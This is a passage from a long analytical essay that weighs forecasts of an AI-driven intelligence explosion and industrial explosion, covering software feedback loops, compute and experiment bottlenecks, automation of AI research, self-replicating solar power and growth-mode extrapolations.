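| 1 | about 900-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | about 220 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise by a factor of 600 or more. In their note explaining this figure, effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which immediately makes progress ten times faster if a is 0.75. Effort then grows by 40% a year to maintain that speed, reaching about 620 times its starting level by the end of the decade. The early jump adds many researcher-years, so effort can finish at a lower level than if it had climbed steadily.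 The 40% is slightly too low, because ten years of 4% growth compound to 48%, and correcting it raises the total to about 1,100. For steady growth, they estimate a rate of about 100% a year, while the method above gives about 120%.

None of these corrections changes the conclusion, because 2,700 is far below ten million. A more conservative assumption about software efficiency gives a hundred-thousand-fold rise, which would still produce between 120 and 200 years of progress in the decade, depending on a.

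The choice of equation matters much more. All the results above assume that a stays the same as the research force grows, although nobody has observed a research force growing even a thousandfold in a decade. Perhaps AI researchers would quickly finish all the work that can be done in parallel and then have to wait for tasks that must happen in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of this idea, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. If effort climbed steadily over the decade, progress would reach that speed only at the end. The average speed-up would be about sevenfold, giving about seventy years of progress in the decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

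Seventy years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary. Both equations also model research as thinking alone, leaving out laboratory work and the time it takes.

### When a software feedback loop accelerates

The conservative scenario does not include a software feedback loop, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. If such a loop started, AI research effort could grow much faster.

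Such a loop accelerates only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software performance. Progress continues at a constant rate if it yields exactly one, and the loop fades if it yields less. For example, if the first AI researchers doubled the performance of the next generation, but the following improvement was only 1.5-fold and the one after that smaller still, progress would speed up briefly and then settle down again. With most inventions that help researchers, the feedback fades almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's own engineers presumably benefited too, but photocopiers did not improve explosively as a result.

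Economists use r for the number of doublings in performance that come from one doubling of research input. In the notation of the idea production function, r equals a divided by (1 − b). Figures from Bloom and colleagues give an r of only about 0.3 for the whole economy, so extra thinking alone would not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in technology generally. Research on AI software seems to give much better returns. Chan and colleagues report estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three subfields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% range extends below 1 in two of the three subfields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on an earlier analysis by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who put the chance that a loop would accelerate at roughly even.

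To show how fast an accelerating loop could be, Chan and colleagues average the three estimates. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today.

The averaged value of a, 1.40, is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the speed of progress. This is the opposite of crowding, and it is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.75 that economists use elsewhere. If a were 0.75 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

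Estimates of r could be too high or too low for other reasons. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from added computing power, which would make their estimate too high. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, now an important source of progress, so they may be too low. Whatever its current value, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

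### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a software feedback loop by definition has to work with roughly the chips that already exist, so a million extra AI researchers might just end up waiting to use them.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the answer depends on how large experiments must be to produce useful results. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. More efficient algorithms would not end the compute shortage, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training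 runs by the same proportion.

The objection is much weaker if small experiments are informative enough. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might learn to do this better. It could also plan each experiment more carefully or find improvements that need no experiments. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data, much of which only AI companies could supply.

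Besides computing power, training time also limits progress. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and adding researchers can't eliminate that wait, although developers can keep improving a model after its initial training. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and delay the rest of the work. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle produce explosive growth despite such tasks, but their model includes automated research on hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

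### How much AI research is already automated

When MacAskill and Moorhouse published their forecast in March 2025, AI wrote little of the code at leading AI companies. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were by then producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, because when code becomes easier to produce, people ask for programs they would not have thought worth writing before.

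Anthropic has since published a more direct measure, the share of its research and development work that its model Claude leads while people supervise only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but they still indicate a very rapid change in who does the work.

Automating a share of research may not speed it up by the same proportion. Suppose AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before. The project would finish in 74% of the original time, about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller if people have to check and correct the AI's work, or larger if the AI also helps with the remaining tasks or makes new projects affordable.

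Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves, since progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, staff would have to work about forty times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and offers a guess of five times instead. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already mean that AI was improving much faster than before, though the post's title suggests doubt that the gain was so large.

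Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them, but people judge this badly. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

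Another approach is to look for a speed-up in the models themselves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements of its models up to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The models have improved 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a single strong model. A larger training run could also produce such a jump, with no contribution from automated research.

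Chan and colleagues conclude that automation's productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research makes AI itself improve very fast. They add that newer systems are probably getting close. The group includes Davidson and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it knows the subject unusually well, and some of its members work for companies that are trying to automate their own research.

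Researchers outside that group have long been divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in similar surveys since 2016. To find the reasons behind such views, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming first and then gradually take over the development of AI. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI improving itself. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

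These interviews record the opinions of a group that is far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on self-improving AI, and held the interviews before most of the automation at Anthropic had happened. The companies' researchers had seen more of the technology, but their employers also have a reason to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and one student said that raising the subject could make someone look like a crackpot.

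Fifteen of the interviewees, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Anthropic has since tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project someone else designed is easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work, and it may take that long to discover that a project was a poor choice.

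## How experiments and construction limit the speed

Much of research is waiting and building, which the calculations so far leave out. Chemists wait for crystals to grow, physicists queue for time on a particle accelerator, and drug companies watch patients for years to learn whether a treatment works. Once a design exists, somebody has to build the factory to produce it. If AI could do the thinking in almost no time, these slower activities would limit the speed of progress, and the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in a decade might take much longer.

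### The bottleneck formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program can run when many processors share it but part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. Let s be the share of the original time that goes on work nobody can speed up, and suppose everything else becomes k times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by:

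1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/s. If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments, s is 10%. Even with instant thinking, the project would take a year, so the maximum speedup is tenfold. If the waiting lasts only five weeks, s is about 1% and the maximum is a hundredfold. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would speed up the first project about 9 times and the second about 50 times.

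Making a century of progress in a decade means going ten times as fast on average. If a tenth of all research time were spent waiting for experiments and construction that couldn't be sped up, research could approach that pace but not reach it, however fast the rest of the work became.

The formula describes one project, but a large AI workforce could run many at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions this counterpoint as Gustafson's law, the observation that extra processors can do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. A thousand drug trials could run side by side, but if each takes five years and each round has to build on the results of the last, only two rounds fit in a decade, however many trials each contains. Waiting therefore limits progress most in fields where each discovery depends on the one before.

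### Weak links

Economists have a more flexible version of the same idea, based on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well tasks can replace one another. When σ is below 1, doing vastly more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the scarce tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output. A common example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

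Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If the remaining tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, which gives the bottleneck formula again. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gains smaller. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work that people could do remotely by computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18%.

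Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea inside the laboratory and lets managers move the money that AI saves to the tasks that are still slow. This seemingly small change raises the power in the formula by one, to 1/(1 − σ), and the results are very different:

| Share of costs AI cannot affect | Simple bottleneck formula | Weak links (σ = 0.3), resources stay put | Weak links (σ = 0.3), money moves to slow tasks |
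|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 7-fold | 720-fold |

The last column may be about right when money can shorten the delay, for example by buying microscopes for a laboratory that has too few. If the laboratory is waiting to see whether patients are alive in five years, money does little, and the simple formula is more accurate.

Benjamin Jones's examples use a σ of one half and start from the fact that about two-thirds of research spending goes on people. If AI became infinitely good at everything that research machines now do, progress would go 2.25 times as fast. If it could do only half of what they do, because it can't replace equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, progress would go 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over human tasks as well. If AI also took over a quarter of those tasks, progress could go up to 4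 times as fast, and at 90% it could go up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do about half of what human researchers do, however capable it is. These gains apply when the AI arrives and would shrink later if ideas became harder to find.

Past growth offers the economists some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats an observation by Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

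Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The two futures differ mainly in how quickly machines improve, which can be estimated only roughly from past data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

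Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about how seriously to take weak links, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Some growth models include bottlenecks but do not predict slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, contrasts the work of both Joneses with the explosive-growth model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek.

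GDP is the wrong measure for the argument from maturity. A new weapon or a cheap system of mass surveillance could determine who governs while adding almost nothing to national income. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly argues that GDP may be a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive.

### Ways around slow experiments

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments and equipment will hold research back, but argues that a century's worth of progress in a decade is still more likely than not. One of its reasons is that overall progress is an average over fields. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and the simulation-based parts of biology could supply a century's worth of advances. The arithmetic is sound, since if half of all research went twenty times as fast and the other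 half stopped, the average would be ten times the current speed. But technological maturity requires nearly all capabilities, so a high average is not enough. Fields also depend on one another. Even with a perfect theory of fusion plasma, a reactor would need a wall material that survives years of bombardment, and candidate materials would have to be physically tested under those conditions.

With so much more thinking available, people could also plan experiments far more carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the equivalent of millions of years of human labour going into designing the most useful experiments and analysing their data. How much this would help depends on how much experimenting is now wasted. In medicine, a lot is wasted, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Perfect foresight would yield about ten times as many working drugs from the same number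 of trials, though each trial would take as long as before.

Simulation could replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. It could do so because it learned from protein shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring by experiment. Few fields have this much data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast data-rich biology with physics, where the anomalies that might point to a new theory are rare. They also find that AI helps more with design than with deciding what to ask. Simulation is likely to work best for questions close to ones that experimenters have already answered, which is a drawback if the aim is to reach the limits of technology.

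People would at first run more experiments under AI direction, and robots would later take over. Robots can work through the night, which roughly triples the hours a laboratory is in use, but they cannot make cells divide faster. Someone also has to build the robots, and that problem matters more than any of the others.

To allow for all these difficulties, the paper raises its estimate of how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade, from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. That adjustment is reasonable if more thinking can make up for slow experiments, but more thinking can't shorten a fixed wait. In the ten-year project with one year of experiments, making the thinking ten thousand times faster instead of a thousand times raises the overall speed-up only from 9.91 to 9.99.

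### Mathematics and machines in 2026

The year 2026 has been a partial test of these limits, because AI became very strong at research that needs no equipment. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One batch of AI work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. AI also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time needed to solve some hard problems. A year earlier, AI had found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

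Robots are improving too, but they are nowhere near that level. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse rated general-purpose robots about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Factory work also demands great reliability, because errors compound. A robot that got each step right 96% of the time would complete a twenty-step job correctly only 44% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes.

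Medical trials have hardly sped up. A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women began enrolling in 2021, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The software reads a scan almost at once, but to learn whether it caught the cancers that mattered, the researchers had to wait about two years after each screening and count the tumours that appeared in the meantime. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

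Benjamin Jones predicted this pattern in 2025. He expected very large gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software, and modest gains where experiments are a large part of it, as in drug development and particle physics. But mathematics is an extreme case, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Most fields have some theory to speed up but also equipment to wait for, and one year's results cannot show how a typical field will fare.

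### Slow diffusion

Even a finished invention changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for gradual change on this point. They distinguish between invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider process by which its use spreads). For a sufficiently disruptive technology, diffusion may require new kinds of firm, new social norms and new laws. They argue that diffusion is slow in safety-critical areas.

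Narayanan's slides, *AI Normal Technology*, argue that speed limits at every stage will make AI's transformative effects unfold over decades. A system that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell, which is one reason self-driving cars took so long. The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Early owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, with little benefit, and productivity rose only after they rearranged the whole building around many small motors.

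This argument is persuasive about hospitals and insurance offices but less so about power, because a government or company that leads in AI may not need anyone else to adopt it. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years while the rest of the world carried on as before. Binder points out that in an economy doubling every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* seems to accept this limit. It uses slow diffusion to argue that AI will affect jobs slowly, but it answers worries about misuse with a separate argument that societies can make themselves more resilient.

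Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so wide use leads to better products. A leader that kept its systems to itself would lose much of that experience. It would also have to wait like anyone else for mines, power stations and chip factories to be built, unless machines could build them.

### The industrial explosion

Every new factory has needed workers, so machines have never multiplied by themselves. An industrial explosion would begin once AI and robots could do nearly all the work of building more factories and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and thought that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make economic growth ten times as fast. They warned against high confidence, partly because nobody can quickly accumulate land, energy and capital.

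In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and move more slowly, partly because physical work is harder to automate. Robots also take longer to multiply than software. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but one with a perfect robot would need years to make its first million.

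1. AI directs human workers. Phones or headsets watch what each person does and suggest improvements, while other systems reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the supply of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared. Together that is about a tenfold increase in physical output.
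2. Robots run the factories, including those that make robots. At first their number would double in about a year.
3. Very small machines do the building, because small things copy themselves faster than large ones. The doubling time could then fall to weeks or days.

The tenfold gain in the first stage is probably an overestimate. Some firms are more productive than others partly because they have better equipment, which advice through a headset does not provide.

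Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates for the second stage. The first uses American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as their factories and machines were worth. At that rate, machinery could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, lengthens the time to between one and two years. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

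The estimates for the third stage come mainly from animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so organisms with brains can reproduce quickly. Epoch calls such comparisons weak evidence, which seems right because animals don't need to manufacture computer chips to reproduce.

Binder uses better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. These tables can be used to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots replaced its workers and it reinvested everything it made. With American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows more slowly because there is little point in building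 many more factories when nobody would be free to staff them.

Progress would be slower at first. If AI able to do all human work arrived tomorrow, there would be few robots and few machines to make them. Binder calculates that electricity generation would then take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Binder also argues that a bottleneck would still leave room for a large expansion. Suppose robots could do nineteen tasks out of twenty. The people who had done those nineteen could all move to the last one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Economists cite this same ceiling as a constraint, using the formula 1/s, where s is the share of tasks that robots can't do, here 5%. A twentyfold limit is reassuring if the concern is yearly growth rates over a century, but for someone worried about the balance of power, a twentyfold expansion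 of industry within a decade is most of the danger.

Economists have also asked who would buy all the extra output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that becomes more efficient the more it bakes, until people want no more pizza. It argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That may well be right for consumer goods, but governments that fear one another have other reasons to buy, and Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind.

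However, a calculation of the fastest possible growth is not a forecast. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the EA Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder replies to the main political objection, that governments would regulate the robots, by arguing that some country would always be tempted to allow them. But that shows only that a ban would be hard to keep up forever, and even a twenty-year ban would matter a great deal to an argument about the coming decades.

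### Solar panels that pay for themselves in days

Energy is the slowest industry to reproduce itself in Binder's tables. If today's solar panels had to supply all the electricity, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall by more than half, because a panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as went into making it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder therefore asks how quickly a solar power system could recover the energy used to build it if engineers designed it solely for that purpose.

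Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help power the production of more panels, so Binder's design lasts one year and consists of little more than a very thin layer of light-absorbing material and a protective film. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. If nothing else took time or energy, it could double every week. Adding the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and adding the time needed to make the materials and build the factories raises it to 16. Binder tried four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long power lines, and added up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain. The doubling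 time stayed between about ten days and a month.

The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and covering all land with such panels would supply about 6,000. Taken literally, a doubling time of 16 days implies reaching that level in less than five months. At Murphy's steady growth rate of 2.3% a year, reaching a similar level would take 275 years.

Something other than energy would limit growth first. The design needs a robot workforce that does not exist and a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the cells contain, would run out at around 100 terawatts, though seawater holds more iodine and other recipes might avoid caesium. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could well be harder to multiply than power stations because their supply chains are much longer. The calculation does show that energy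 alone would not stop an automated economy from doubling within weeks.

### How hard particular technologies are

Binder's design is unusual because it starts from a particular machine. In a July 2026 essay, Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone does this. It says forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but many then assume that enough capable AI could build more or less anything in a year or two. For example, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that a civilization of superhuman AI agents would, after a year or two, probably invent things like spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will rapidly surpass human experts. Whether AI could then produce such spacecraft so quickly depends on how hard they are to build, which few people have tried to find out.

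Epoch proposes a three-step method:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, for instance how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Even if nobody can model a mind far cleverer than their own, Epoch argues that we can still judge some of what such minds could develop. If a billion AI systems no better than top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. If the expert-level systems would fail, cleverer ones might still succeed, but considering the expert-level case would at least help the two sides see what they disagree about.

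People have sometimes worked out technologies on paper long before anyone built them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one left the atmosphere, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch acknowledges that it picked successful examples. Both cases also show how long it can take to get from a correct calculation to a working machine, a delay that automated research is supposed to shorten.

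The most ambitious analysis of this kind is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who studied probes that could land in another star system, copy themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. They took a probe design from the 1980s, added a procedure for dismantling planets to obtain material and energy, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. If they are right, neither physics nor a shortage of raw materials puts the last stage of Bostrom's expansion beyond the reach of people now alive. But a design that obeys the laws of physics can still fail in many ways when somebody builds it, and a machine that copies itself without human help needs many rounds of testing. Epoch's second and third steps would have to establish how many rounds, and how long each would take a given number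 of AI engineers. The only public study Epoch knows of that attempts anything similar is Binder's study of solar panels.

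## Whether technological maturity could arrive within decades

The date of technological maturity depends on how much progress remains as well as how fast it comes. A century of progress in ten years would not by itself make civilization technologically mature. The world has had a century of progress since 1926 and is still far from most of the limits that physicists have calculated.

### Distance and speed

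Call the progress that the world makes in one year at recent rates an ordinary year. A century in a decade then means ten ordinary years per calendar year. The conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which fits over 300 ordinary years into a decade, comes to about 30. The essay on growth from the Center on Long-Term Risk collects several estimates of how long present trends could continue before they hit a physical limit. Dividing those estimates by the two speeds gives these waiting times:

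| Limit | Ordinary years away | Wait at 10 per year | Wait at 30 per year | Rise in research effort by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 250 | 25 years | 8 years | 18,000-fold |
| All sunlight reaching Earth (Murphy) | 400 | 40 years | 13 years | 6.5-million-fold |
| All computation any civilization could do (Krauss and Starkman) | 600 | 60 years | 20 years | 17-billion-fold |
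| The Sun's whole output (Murphy) | 1,350 | 135 years | 45 years | 10²³-fold |

The last column is a reason to trust the top row more than the bottom one. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, ordinary progress relies on a research force that grows by about 4% a year. After 250 ordinary years that force would be 18,000 times its present size, and AI researchers would have to match it just to keep up the ordinary pace. Going ten times as fast would multiply the required effort by another 10 to 100, depending on how much researchers hinder one another. The ten-million-fold rise in the conservative scenario is enough for that. The bottom row would require effort to rise by a factor of 10²³, roughly as much as Davidson thinks effective compute could grow using all the energy available on Earth.

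The speed would not stay constant either. Suppose research effort jumped a million-fold and then stopped growing. If crowding did no harm, the first year would bring about 270 ordinary years of progress and the second only about 18 more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a further reason to expect AI to reach a maximum growth rate before it reaches a maximum level of ability. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, but designing a better training method takes months and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. The quick improvements soon run out if the slow ones don't keep pace, so there is probably a minimum time between one generation of AI and the next.

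The rows about energy measure the size of industry more than the state of technology. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the years until energy use reaches each limit as k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must rise. For the Sun's whole output, k is about 30.6, so the wait is about 1,020 years at 3% growth and 204 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use. But data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so total demand can't grow at anything like 15% until AI accounts for much of it. Nachtrieb and Smith don't expect AI to match all other uses until around 2050.

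If robots built an economy whose energy use doubled every year, after about 13 years it would use as much power as reaches Earth in sunlight, and after about 44 years as much as the Sun's whole output. Engineers might design the solar collectors in the first few years and spend the next four decades building them.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson arrived at a similar timescale by extrapolating economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted two million years of estimated world output to a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at a steady pace. Output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry.

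Each new mode was therefore between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's later article in IEEE Spectrum, concludes that after another such jump output would double in between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. The shorter range fits Hanson's preferred version of the model, in which the industrial mode has not yet fully taken over and will eventually double output every 6.3 years.

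At today's growth rate, output would double about 667 times in ten thousand years. If output doubled every 15 days, the same growth would take about 27 years. The galaxy has too few atoms for any economy to grow that much, so growth would have to stop sooner. If energy use rose in step with output, it would match the Sun's power output after 44 doublings, or less than two years. Hanson also considers a much slower mode in which output doubles every two years for twenty doublings, more than in any growth mode so far. That mode would last forty years. He thinks it very likely that the economy would reach fundamental limits "within a few decades at most" once such growth began.

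This is weak evidence, because the pattern consists of only two jumps. Hanson sometimes adds earlier eras in which animal brains or the universe grew, but that growth wasn't economic. The two economic jumps differ by a factor of four, and nobody has shown why a third should resemble either. The early figures are also reconstructions, which economists inferred from ancient population estimates that are largely guesswork.

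Hanson's results depend heavily on the choice of model. Two versions fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. His preferred version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next growth mode. The other gives four possible values from 0.05 to 4 years, so 667 doublings could take from 33 years to almost 2,700. Hanson also checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The other version would have predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred version only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the full arrival of the industrial mode forty years too late.

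The date of the next jump is even less certain. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) uses a different method, based on the supply of investment, and puts fast growth about a century and a half away. In one version of the growth-mode paper's abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate modes. Still, growth rates have risen by large factors before, which is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay near 3% a year.

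### Forecasts with dates

Other forecasts start from what AI might be able to do. The shortest, a forecast by Cotra that Epoch AI criticizes, covers molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and very fast spacecraft. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives about five years for nanotechnology and self-copying space probes. Cotra made a broader forecast in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* Two slower scenarios come from *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 post (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), and *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, by a blogger who often argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects.

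| Forecast | What arrives | When | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | Near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology | A year or two after a superhuman AI population starts work | Able researchers are the main thing in short supply |
| *The future will be weirder than that* | Nanotechnology and self-copying probes | About five years | AI does everything 100 times as fast |
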